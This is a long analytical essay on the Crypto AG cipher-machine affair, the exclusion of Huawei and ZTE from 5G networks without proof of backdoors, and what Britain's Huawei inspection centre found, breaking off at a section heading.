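Egypt was harder to persuade. When Widman questioned its officials, they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, and he concluded that they were guessing. They were right to be suspicious, however. Egypt eventually bought from an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled at the time. Egypt may still have gained from the move, because most Mils equipment used one-time keys, which are unbreakable if handled properly.

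### The engineers who made real repairs

Peter Frutiger, the head of research, made the Syrian repair. He had already strengthened the MCC-314 in 1974, after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness in it. When Syria's traffic suddenly became unreadable, the NSA complained, and Wagner dismissed Frutiger in March 1977. This alarmed the agencies, which would rather have kept him quiet on the payroll. The NSA had tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

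Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, when he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation, worked with the CIA and the NSA, and left because his conscience troubled him. He may therefore be a poor example of an employee whom the owners deceived.

NSA officials had warned that Mengia Caflisch was "too bright to remain unwitting", and she broke the repaired HC-500 cipher soon after she arrived. She kept her job until 1995, and Spoerndli stayed for 16 years in all, but managers replaced their best ciphers with weaker ones. Wagner eventually admitted to a few researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took him to mean that the German government imposed restrictions, and this partial truth seems to have subdued them.

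A customer who met Spoerndli would have met a competent engineer who wanted the machines to be secure. His sincerity had some value, since engineers like him sometimes got a real repair to a customer before the agencies could intervene. But it was poor evidence about the finished product, because other people chose its cipher. Customers would have learned more from what happened to the engineers' improvements. Syria, for example, might have noticed that the man who had fixed its machines lost his job soon afterwards.

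### Public warnings

Clues had reached the public well before the company's first serious scandal. James Bamford's 1982 book drew on the letters between Friedman and Hagelin. In April 1986 President Reagan accused Libya of bombing a Berlin discotheque, and described messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin in enough detail to show that the United States had decrypted them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's salesman, at length that year, but Iran remained a customer.

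Iran arrested Bühler in Tehran in March 1992 and released him about nine months later, after Crypto AG paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided. Bühler did not know who owned the company or that its machines were weak. Crypto AG dismissed him two months after he came home. He told the press that the company built backdoors for German and American intelligence, and he made his case on Swiss television in March 1994. Frutiger appeared in a report on the affair with his identity concealed. Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor, went on television to deny charges he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation.

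The Swiss federal police investigated the company twice. The fullest account is GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. In 1977 the company's former head of research, evidently Frutiger, told the police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police consulted the army's signals office, which proposed obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it on paper. The office did not obtain one until 1982, from a neighbouring country.

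A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the charge. It had found that the machine's logic circuits did not match the user manual's description, so manipulation remained a possible explanation. The office then gave priority to Switzerland's own machines and had no resources left for the police's question.

The second inquiry followed Bühler's accusations. In 1994 the police interviewed him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the rest had merely heard rumours. According to the final report, in May 1995, the police had not discovered who really owned the company. Crypto Museum says that the police also examined machines then and found no evidence, but the GPDel report mentions only interviews. The museum may have had the earlier test in mind. In July 1997, at Crypto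 AG's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising an investigation that had ended without a result. The company could have shown the letter to nervous customers.

On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on the 1975 meeting at which the NSA's Nora Mackebee had posed as a consultant. Grupe blamed "disgruntled employees" and called everything else "pure invention". Three years later the journalist Wayne Madsen repeated many of the allegations correctly, but suggested that the machines sent out the secret key with the message, which only the CSE-280 did. A customer who tested an ordinary desk machine for such a *hidden channel* would have found nothing, and might have dismissed the rest of Madsen's article.

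Around 2000 Armin Huber, Grupe's successor, issued a formal denial. He argued that no third party could be involved because an impenetrable Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG. But this arrangement showed only that outsiders could not identify the owner.

### Who left and who stayed

At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG over the affair. The Daily Herald article names Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. It is unclear whether any of the five came back. Argentina, Italy and Egypt had earlier complained about weak ciphers, so the news may have mattered most to governments that already had their own evidence.

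Iran had arrested Bühler but resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately, possibly because the arrest was not about the machines. Crypto Museum reports that the Iranian charges concerned spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, with no mention of rigged equipment, although the Daily Herald article presents the arrest as a late response to old suspicions. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of a former prime minister. If so, we can infer little from Iran's return to the company about how it weighed the evidence of a backdoor.

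Iran would also have had trouble finding a safer supplier. Gretag, the Swiss competitor whose ciphers had resisted the NSA, had belonged to the American company AT&T since 1991. Omnisec, another Swiss firm, secretly belonged to the CIA. The BND and CIA papers list more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western intelligence controlled to some degree, including Philips and Siemens.

A customer that refused a suspect product might still end up with a compromised one. In the 1980s Turkey turned down a Siemens cipher machine, the T-1000/CA, probably because it expected the cipher to be weak. The NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips then arranged for Turkey to receive a modified T-1000/CA that looked like an Aroflex, a secure machine made for NATO. The NSA could still read Turkish diplomatic traffic.

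Crypto AG also tried to keep its customers by cutting prices and spreading damaging stories about Gretag. According to the BND's history, it sent an executive to Saudi Arabia, its biggest customer in 1981, with ten Rolex watches in his luggage. An official who accepted one would have had a personal reason not to ask for an investigation.

Some customers left for reasons that had little to do with the scandal. Iraq had largely stopped buying by the late 1980s because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and other governments were also building their own equipment. Crypto AG had its first year without a profit in 1987, five years before Bühler's arrest. This makes it hard to tell how much of the later decline came from distrust.

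Rumours alone seem to have put off few buyers for long. But most of the evidence for this comes from the operation's owners, who had more reason to record the customers they kept than those who never approached the company. The Soviet Union and China, for example, never bought from the company, so they had no complaints for Widman to answer. Still, few governments can have avoided the company in the 1970s, when it was the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 per cent of the world market for cipher equipment.

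### Others who read the traffic

From autumn 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines, according to the GPDel report. The service already had this information while the Swiss police were interviewing employees, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company.

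The Swiss service wanted to exploit the weakness itself. It collected technical details of the ciphers and lists of the countries that had bought them, and later obtained this information with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew of the arrangement. A briefing note of March 1994 for the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, did not identify the owners.

The intelligence service did not tell any defence minister about the arrangement until August 2019, when it already knew that journalists were investigating. According to the CIA's history, a member of Crypto AG's board told Villiger the truth in the 1990s. Villiger assumed that he had spoken to the man about the company, but did not remember being told this. The delegation could not establish whether he had been.

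The delegation concluded that the collaboration had been legal, but that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also acknowledged that the intelligence had been useful. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* quotes delegation member Philippe Bauer, who cited a hostage crisis in Libya as an example.

The Swiss knew that Crypto AG's machines were rigged but still bought from another rigged supplier. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes how Omnisec sold less secure machines to Swiss federal agencies. According to Swiss television, the buyers included the foreign intelligence service, which was exploiting Crypto AG's customers in the same way. The defence ministry discovered the security gap at some point between 2002 and 2008 and then closed it.

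Other countries used the weakness without owning any part of the company. In 1976 Denmark, Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands were among the founders or early partners of a secret alliance for intercepting communications, which France also joined. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed its existence. The members exchanged details of Crypto AG's weakened ciphers. The technology news site Computable reports that both the alliance and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could read Belgium's messages.

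The Dutch may also have played a part in the Falklands War. According to the CIA's history, Washington passed intelligence from Argentine messages to London, but Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the ciphers. Cuba apparently read some H-460 traffic as well, so customers had more to fear than the two governments that had planted the weakness.

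### After the disclosure

The revelations of February 2020 gave customers far better evidence than any rumour, but drew little public reaction. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, published at the end of that year, found that the states under surveillance were particularly quiet. It suggested that any government that commented would be admitting its own negligence. On 21 December, Swiss prosecutors dropped their case over the company's export applications.

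The successor company that had bought the international business collapsed within months of the disclosure. In July 2020 it was about to lay off 83 of its 85 staff. The Swiss government had suspended its general export licence and then refused to decide on individual applications, so the collapse does not show that customers had left. By 10 June the old company's successors had 15 applications pending. Some buyers apparently still wanted their deliveries, although some of the orders may have dated from before the disclosure.

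Neither Swissinfo nor Crypto Museum names a spied-on government that changed how it buys cipher equipment because of what it learned in 2020. Some may have done so quietly, since states have good reason not to announce that they are replacing their cipher machines.

One proposed change did result directly from the disclosure. The delegation recommended that the Swiss federal government stop buying encryption from foreign suppliers, although all its evidence indicated that Switzerland had received only strong machines from Crypto AG. It reasoned that Swiss officials had kept their machines secure because they could examine them and influence their design, which was possible only with a manufacturer that developed and built its products in Switzerland. Because Crypto AG had developed and built its products there under foreign owners, the delegation added that a supplier should also be able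 to prove that it was Swiss-owned.

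## Why governments excluded Huawei and ZTE without proof of a backdoor

The Swiss delegation wanted officials to ask who owned a supplier, even though the machines Switzerland had received appeared sound. Between 2012 and 2020, several governments took a similar approach to mobile networks, restricting Huawei and ZTE without publishing evidence that either company had planted a backdoor. The governments worried that Beijing might order the companies to help spy on a network or shut it down.

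### What the maker of a 5G network can reach

Unlike most of Crypto AG's machines, a mobile network is always connected, and the company that built it often keeps working on it for years.

When somebody opens a web page on a phone, it sends a radio signal to a nearby base station. The base stations form the radio network, or edge, and pass the traffic by cable or microwave link to the core, the central systems that check who the subscriber is, track the phone and route its data. The standard radio encryption protects traffic only as far as the base station, so equipment there can read anything the website or app has not encrypted itself.

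In the 5G toolbox (the NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks*, 2020), the EU's national cybersecurity authorities rated the parts of a network by sensitivity. They rated the core critical, base stations high, and routers and similar equipment moderate to high. They also singled out the lawful-interception functions, which let authorities tap a subscriber's calls under a legal order. An intruder there could listen to the same calls and learn whom the police were watching, which would help a foreign intelligence service find out whether its agents were under suspicion.

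Equipment makers also have legitimate access to the networks they supply. Their engineers log in remotely to repair faults the operator can't fix, and some operators pay the equipment maker to run parts of the network. *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012) warned that a contractor could use this authorised access to spy while appearing to help.

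A 5G vendor could also deliver equipment with no hidden functions, pass every inspection, and add one in a software update years later. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, had to weaken a cipher before the machine left the factory or get the customer to fit new chips.

### Keeping the edge apart from the core

For a time, governments thought they could use a suspect vendor safely by keeping its equipment out of the network's core. Australia's 4G carriers, for example, used Huawei's radio equipment but not its core equipment, according to The Strategist's *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network*.

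5G makes it harder to separate a network's core from its edge. Services such as remote surgery need a very fast response, so operators can move some core functions to computers near the base stations to avoid sending data to a distant core and back. The Australian Government (2018) expected the distinction between core and edge to disappear over time. It argued that an attacker could then use equipment at the edge to get around the controls that protect the core, and said it had found no combination of technical measures that reduced the risk enough.

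Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, took the same view. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) quotes him arguing that the distinction "collapses in 5G networks". Mcguirk (2018) reported his warning that Australia could not have adequately protected its power grids, water supplies and hospitals if Huawei and ZTE had helped build the network.

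Britain's National Cyber Security Centre disagreed in January 2020. The NCSC (2020) listed dozens of sensitive functions and advised operators not to use a suspect vendor for any of them. The list defined the core by what the equipment does, so the advice still excluded Huawei from a core function that an operator moved to a cabinet beside a base station. For the rest of the network, the NCSC thought that capping a suspect vendor's share at 35 per cent would keep the risk manageable.

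This answers the point about functions moving, but not the worry that a compromised base station could be used to attack its neighbours. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the Australian agency, called the British model flawed and outdated in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2020* (2020). The EU authorities took a position between the British and Australian ones, agreeing that 5G makes base stations more sensitive but leaving each member state to decide how much to restrict.

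### The decisions of 2012 to 2020

In February 2011, Huawei published an open letter that denied the security concerns and invited the US government to investigate the company. The House intelligence committee, which Rogers chaired, began the first major investigation that November and included ZTE. Its staff interviewed executives in Shenzhen, and the committee held a public hearing.

Huawei and ZTE gave the U.S. House Intelligence Committee almost no internal documents. ZTE said that answering some requests would expose it to prosecution under China's state-secrets laws. In October 2012 the committee's leaders, Mike Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, concluded that neither company could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. They recommended keeping both out of government systems and urged private carriers to buy elsewhere.

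The committee did not try to review the products' technical weaknesses, and it acknowledged that the companies' evasiveness did not prove wrongdoing. The published evidence shows that both companies were secretive and had ties to the Chinese state, but not that either had spied through its products. The committee said a classified annex added to its concerns, but outsiders can't assess that claim.

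On 13 August 2018, Congress acted on part of the advice through Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 (Mazzant, 2020, *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*). The section bars federal agencies from buying systems that rely substantially on Huawei or ZTE equipment, and from contracting with firms that use such systems. It exempts equipment that can neither redirect nor inspect users' traffic. Private carriers that did no business with the government could still buy from both companies.

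Section 889 as enacted gives no reason for the ban. An earlier draft listed 15 findings. One described a Senate hearing at which six intelligence chiefs indicated by a show of hands that they would not use Huawei or ZTE products. Another quoted former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said in 2013 that Huawei had shared detailed knowledge of foreign networks with the Chinese state. Hayden alleged actual help with intelligence, but none of the 15 findings identified a backdoor.

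Ten days after Section 889 became law, Australian ministers issued guidance warning carriers that they might fail in their legal duty to protect 5G networks if they used vendors likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named no company or country, and neither did later guidance from Australia's infrastructure-security centre (CISC, 2025).

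In January 2020 Britain and the EU each published a more detailed approach. The NCSC called Huawei a *high-risk vendor*, which here means a supplier that a government restricts because of who may control it, whatever tests of its products show. The NCSC's own criteria were broader and included the quality of a vendor's engineering. It gave five reasons for listing Huawei:

- Huawei already had a large share of the British market.
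- Chinese law could oblige it to act against British interests.
- The Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and would continue to do so.
- Huawei's engineering was poor and its processes opaque, as British testing had found.
- American sanctions threatened its ability to supply and support its products.

Britain nevertheless allowed Huawei a limited role, because excluding it would have left operators with too few suppliers. The NCSC had already ruled out ZTE in 2018, judging that the risks of using its equipment "cannot be mitigated" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC*). In 2020 it advised that no network should contain equipment from two high-risk vendors.

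The EU toolbox recommended that member states assess each supplier and restrict those they considered high-risk, excluding them from sensitive parts of the network where necessary. The authorities described the likelihood of interference by a non-EU government as a key factor and thought that technical measures alone could not deal with this risk.

On 14 July 2020 Britain reversed its January decision. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave operators a 2027 deadline to remove the Huawei 5G equipment they had.

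Sweden followed on 20 October. Its telecoms regulator, which was about to auction 5G frequencies, barred licence holders from using Huawei or ZTE products for central functions and gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove existing ones. The regulator relied on assessments by the armed forces and the security service, which pointed to the Chinese state's influence over private companies. *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* (Kara, 2026) contrasts Sweden's binding measures with the voluntary guidance used by many other member states.

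### Trade rivalry and American pressure

China and the two companies said that security was a pretext. TechCentral reported that the Chinese government accused Australia of discrimination and political bias, and DW reported that Huawei's Australian arm denied that Beijing controlled it. In its reply to the House committee, published by Converge Digest, ZTE said that most of the equipment in American networks came from Western vendors and their Chinese manufacturing partners, whom the committee had left out. Both companies had made this complaint during the inquiry, and the committee had already addressed it in its report by arguing that ownership and history matter as well as the place of manufacture. But the committee also recommended investigating unfair Chinese trade practices, so it clearly had commercial concerns too.

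President Trump's treatment of ZTE also made American policy look negotiable. Lawfare's *Huawei Technologies v. U.S* notes that he rescued the company from a Commerce Department penalty in 2018. The penalty was for violating sanctions, not for spying, but a government that considered ZTE a grave danger had little reason to save it.

Protectionism is a weaker explanation for the bans than it seems. Huawei's main rivals in radio equipment were Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and NEC, none of them American, British or Australian. Sweden did have a national champion in Ericsson, but the company's chief executive publicly criticised the Swedish ban. He had reason to fear retaliation against the company's business in China.

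American pressure better explains Britain's reversal, partly because the British government said American action had caused it. Hansard's *UK Telecommunications* (2020) records that when MPs asked the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, what had changed since January, he cited the new US sanctions.

In May 2020 Washington had restricted the use of American technology to make chips that Huawei designed. The NCSC said this mattered for security because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or recreate chip-making tools that had taken the industry decades to develop. Either way, British evaluators would have to assess unfamiliar products that Huawei had developed in a hurry. The sanctions might also stop Huawei from sending designs to the British centre that tested its equipment, because Huawei owned the centre.

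This reasoning is specific and plausible. The NCSC expected the Americans to keep adjusting the sanctions until they worked, so waiting would probably not have helped. But the United States had created the new risk on which Britain based its decision, and Britain had learned nothing new about Chinese intentions since January. The July decision is therefore not independent evidence about Huawei's honesty.

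### From finding a backdoor to predicting an order

Despite differences in motive and scope, most of these governments were asking a similar question: could the vendor's own government make it plant a backdoor, or hand over its access, while the equipment was in use? Engineers study a product to find out whether it already contains a backdoor, but to answer this question officials have to study ownership, law and the conduct of a foreign state. ECIPE's *5G and National Security* made this point about the Australian guidance, and compared it to the distrust of American online services after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance.

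The change made sense because a good test result is weak evidence about future updates. Rogers and Ruppersberger added that finding every flaw in a complex product is a monumental task, and virtually impossible if a clever insider has planted some of them. They also noted that if the company's executives refused to help, Chinese intelligence could recruit a technician instead. The Crypto AG case makes both points more credible, because the agencies designed flaws to look like accidents and needed only a few people inside the company.

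The comparison with Crypto AG is also limited, because the CIA and the BND owned that company and never had to compel it. Nobody has published comparable evidence that Beijing controls Huawei's designs, so the 5G exclusions rest on a forecast of what Beijing might do, not on a documented history like Crypto AG's.

### What China's intelligence law requires

The forecast depended partly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. The NCSC cited the law as a reason to treat Huawei as high-risk. The Strategist's *Huawei highlights China's expansion dilemma* argued in 2018 that China's laws were a bigger problem than any backdoor and made the company unsuitable for Australia's 5G network.

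Huawei replied in 2018 by giving the US telecoms regulator a legal opinion it had commissioned, a declaration by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. They argued that no Chinese law authorises the government to order an equipment maker to plant backdoors or spyware. In their reading, the words "in accordance with law" limit Article 7, and Article 8 protects companies by requiring intelligence work to respect their lawful rights. The law firm Clifford Chance reviewed the declaration but said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

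Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the declaration addressed the wrong question. He argued that the Chinese party-state does not need a statute to make demands of a company, and that a company has no independent court in which to resist them. On this view, Huawei would have to obey even if Zhong Lun was right about the text.

Clarke's argument is the more persuasive on what Beijing could do, but if the state can compel companies without the 2017 law, adopting it should have raised the estimated risk only a little. The House committee had reached its conclusion five years earlier, citing an older state-security law that let officials inspect any organisation's communications equipment. Neither argument shows how likely Beijing is to give such an order. It might choose not to, since Huawei would lose much of its foreign business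 if the order were exposed. Huawei's denials don't settle the matter, because the secrecy duty would oblige it to conceal any order.

Other countries also compel companies. In December 2018, four months after its 5G guidance, Australia passed a law that lets its agencies require technology firms to help them access communications, though not by building in a "systemic weakness". The EU toolbox distinguishes between such laws by giving particular weight to foreign laws that lack legislative or democratic checks. That distinction is reasonable, but it would not have protected a state that feared American or German spying, because Crypto AG was based in one democracy and belonged to the intelligence services of two others.

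### A rule for exclusion

The governments' reasoning fits a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the vendor's government will successfully use the vendor against the network while the equipment is in service. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of replacing the vendor. A government should exclude the vendor when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

None of the governments published such a calculation, but Britain did publish costs. *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020) gives a total of up to £2 billion. If a hostile state's use of the network in a crisis would cost Britain £100 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 2 / 100, or 2 per cent. Spread over ten years of service, that is about 0.2 per cent a year. An official who saw a 3 per cent chance of such use over those ten years could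 therefore recommend exclusion.

The rule also shows how two governments with the same view of Beijing could reach different decisions. In the next table *p* is 3 per cent, and all the figures are invented:

| Equipment | Loss *L* | Expected loss *p* × *L* | Replacement cost *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | £80bn | £2.4bn | £0.3bn | Exclude |
| Radio network, if the core stays separate | £20bn | £0.6bn | £1.7bn | Keep |
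| Radio network, if an attack can spread to the core | £80bn | £2.4bn | £1.7bn | Exclude |

Britain's policy in January 2020 resembles the case where the core stays separate from the radio network. Australia believed an attack could spread between them, so it excluded the vendors from both.

The cost of a ban depends on its timing. Australia decided before its carriers had built their 5G networks, while British operators already had Huawei equipment on their masts. Dowden told MPs that banning new purchases would delay the rollout by a year and cost up to £500 million, according to Hansard, and that removing installed equipment would cost hundreds of millions more. A government that waits for proof of a backdoor may no longer be able to afford a ban once it has that proof. *C* should also include the risk of depending on fewer suppliers, which the NCSC took seriously enough to keep some Huawei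 equipment in service even after the reversal.

### Spies who do not need the vendor

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several major US telephone companies. They took large numbers of call records, intercepted some conversations of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers got in by exploiting known flaws in network equipment, including routers made by the American company Cisco, and did not need Huawei's help.

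This is a serious objection to the simple rule, because *p* must include only the danger that exclusion would remove. Suppose the chance of a damaging Chinese intrusion is 33 per cent with Huawei equipment and 30 per cent without it. Exclusion would then reduce the risk by 3 percentage points. If spending the same money on fixing old routers would reduce it by 10 points, the government should do that first.

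EU authorities acknowledged in 2020 that a capable state would look for weaknesses in any supplier's products, but said that influence over the supplier could make an attack much easier and more severe. Recovery would also be harder. An operator that discovers a hacker can install the vendor's security update and change its passwords, but it can't trust the update if the vendor is working with the attacker.

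Salt Typhoon therefore weakens the claim that excluding Chinese vendors makes a network safe, but it does not show that exclusion is pointless. It also supports the governments' view that China wants this kind of access and will take risks to get it.

### How the rule can be abused

Officials can justify almost any exclusion by assuming a large enough loss, *L*. If they put the loss from a wartime failure of the whole network at £2 trillion, a £2 billion replacement passes the test when the probability, *p*, is one in a thousand. Nobody can measure *p* that precisely. A government that wanted to protect a domestic company could decide on the exclusion first, then choose numbers to justify it and keep them classified.

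An excluded vendor may also have no way to clear its name. Rogers and Ruppersberger told the Chinese companies how to earn more trust, for instance by listing on a Western stock exchange and accepting more independent review. Section 889 offers Huawei no such route. In its complaint against the United States, Huawei pointed out that the ban would remain even if officials found that the company had no connection to the Chinese government. Judge Mazzant upheld the law and, according to IndustryWeek, concluded that Congress had not designed it as a punishment. His ruling means that Congress may exclude a supplier as a precaution, but it does not establish that Congress estimated the danger correctly.

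A government that uses the rule honestly would make the same estimates for every foreign vendor and lower *p* when it got reassuring evidence. It would also have to accept that other governments can use the rule. A host state that buys American AI chips can estimate the chance that the US government will compel their maker to cooperate, and exclude the chips without finding anything wrong with them.

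## What inspection of Huawei equipment found and what it could not settle

Britain had been examining Huawei's equipment for almost ten years when it decided in 2020 to remove the company from its 5G networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, did the work, and its annual reports are probably the most detailed public record of what inspectors have found in the company's products.

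### Who ran the centre

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, signed a major contract with Huawei in 2005, and officials did not tell ministers until the following year. As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government pressed the company to open an evaluation centre, which it did in November 2010. According to the parliamentary report *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2013), Huawei paid all of the centre's costs and employed its staff. The staff were British nationals with security clearance, and their director was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

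The committee objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to, and wanted GCHQ rather than Huawei to employ the centre's staff. Kim Darroch, the prime minister's national security adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's employees had better access to its code and engineers, partly because the company had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He instead recommended an oversight board and a leading role for GCHQ in choosing senior staff.

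The head of the NCSC, the part of GCHQ responsible for cyber security, chaired the new board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments and network operators, along with three more Huawei employees, including the centre's director. GCHQ had the final say in a dispute, but the members agreed unanimously on the reports of 2018 to 2021. Huawei's executives may have softened some of the wording, but their endorsement made it hard for the company to dismiss the criticism in the reports.

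The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere. They found no major problem, but they did find lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC and the operators had formally received them.

### What the inspectors could see

The centre had 22 employees in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2019. They read source code (the instructions that programmers write) and tested equipment in replicas of British operators' networks. They could also question Huawei's design teams and look up known defects in its internal database. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

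Huawei did not begin to release the full range of code the centre needed until March 2012, and even then its headquarters sent only part of it. A team in China was extracting the code for the features that British operators had bought. The inspectors could not tell from the files they had whether Huawei did this for convenience or to hide something. Huawei had sent the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one.

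Inspection had limits even with complete access. GCHQ told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that telecoms equipment contained over a million lines of code and that it was "just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of finding everything.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the members were still satisfied that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". They withdrew that judgement a year later, in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), and did not restore it in the next three reports:

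| Year examined | Products evaluated | Builds matched to source code | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 39 | 1, which no British operator could install | "Only limited assurance", no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | "Only limited assurance", limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Progress on individual problems, "no overall improvement" |

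The fall to 24 evaluations in 2020 was mainly due to the pandemic. The board had lost confidence because Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products from source code, and because it used outside software whose makers would stop supporting it before the products reached end of life. The board did not blame the inspectors for the low assurance and repeatedly called them world-class.

### Whether the inspected code is the code that runs

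A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. Inspectors prefer to read source code because binaries are much harder to read. But a base station in Birmingham runs a binary from China, so someone has to show that this binary was compiled from the source code inspected in Banbury.

The simplest way to check that delivered software came from the inspected source code is a *reproducible build*, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. The inspectors compile the source themselves and compare their file's hash with that of the delivered file. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

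Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one and refuses entry if they differ. On an Intel processor, this decision can depend on a single byte, which in hexadecimal is 75 for "jump if not equal" and 74 for "jump if equal". Changing 75 to 74 flips one bit and could make the program reject the correct password and accept every wrong one. The owner would notice being locked out, so a real saboteur would make a subtler change, but it might not need to be much larger.

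Now suppose the inspectors compile the program and compare their file with the vendor's. The byte counts here are invented:

| How the vendor's file was made | Bytes that differ |
|---|---|
| Same source, same tools | 0 |
| Same, but the compiler records the time of the build | 8 |
| Same source, older compiler | 40,000 |
| Same source, older compiler, one altered jump | 40,001 |

The inspectors can explain the eight bytes because that is where the timestamp should be. But they can't distinguish the third case from the fourth until they have explained tens of thousands of differences.

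Huawei's products resembled these last two cases. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build machines that still held a lot of code and files from earlier jobs. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number had different contents. Inspectors who followed Huawei's build steps could therefore get a different file from Huawei's even if the company had hidden nothing.

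The centre first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011 and failed because it had only part of the code. It achieved its first match, for a broadband product, in 2017, but that version depended on other software that British networks did not have. By the end of 2019 it had matched eight builds. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was matching builds as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process. Britain's four mobile operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and matching one gave no evidence about the others.

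Huawei promised matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Outsiders have struggled to check whether it did so. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had shelved publication of the annual report, although the centre was still working.

The mismatch mainly weakens clean results, because finding nothing wrong in source code is reassuring only if the device runs that code. The Strategist argued that without a match, much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in use. This is too sweeping, because the centre also examined binaries and working equipment, and a flaw found there is real whatever the source code looks like.

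Even a match between the inspectors' build and the vendor's does not rule out a backdoor. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If the vendor supplies such a compiler, the inspectors' build will contain the same backdoor and the two will still match.

### Bad engineering and no reported backdoor

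The centre told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's products in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components.

In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. Both used OpenSSL, a free encryption library that needs regular security updates. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The newer version had six complete copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

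Huawei also broke its own rules on copying data in memory. Unsafe copying functions lack the safe versions' check on how much room there is at the destination, so they can overwrite whatever comes next. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, more than 600 of the direct calls to copying functions, about 11 per cent, used unsafe ones. Some programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

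Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 the company dealt effectively with every vulnerability the centre reported, but the inspectors kept finding the same kinds of weakness.

None of the published reports describes a Chinese state backdoor. In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology, but the NCSC had given an opinion only about the defects the centre had found and had not claimed that the centre had found them all.

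### Why an accident and a planted flaw look alike

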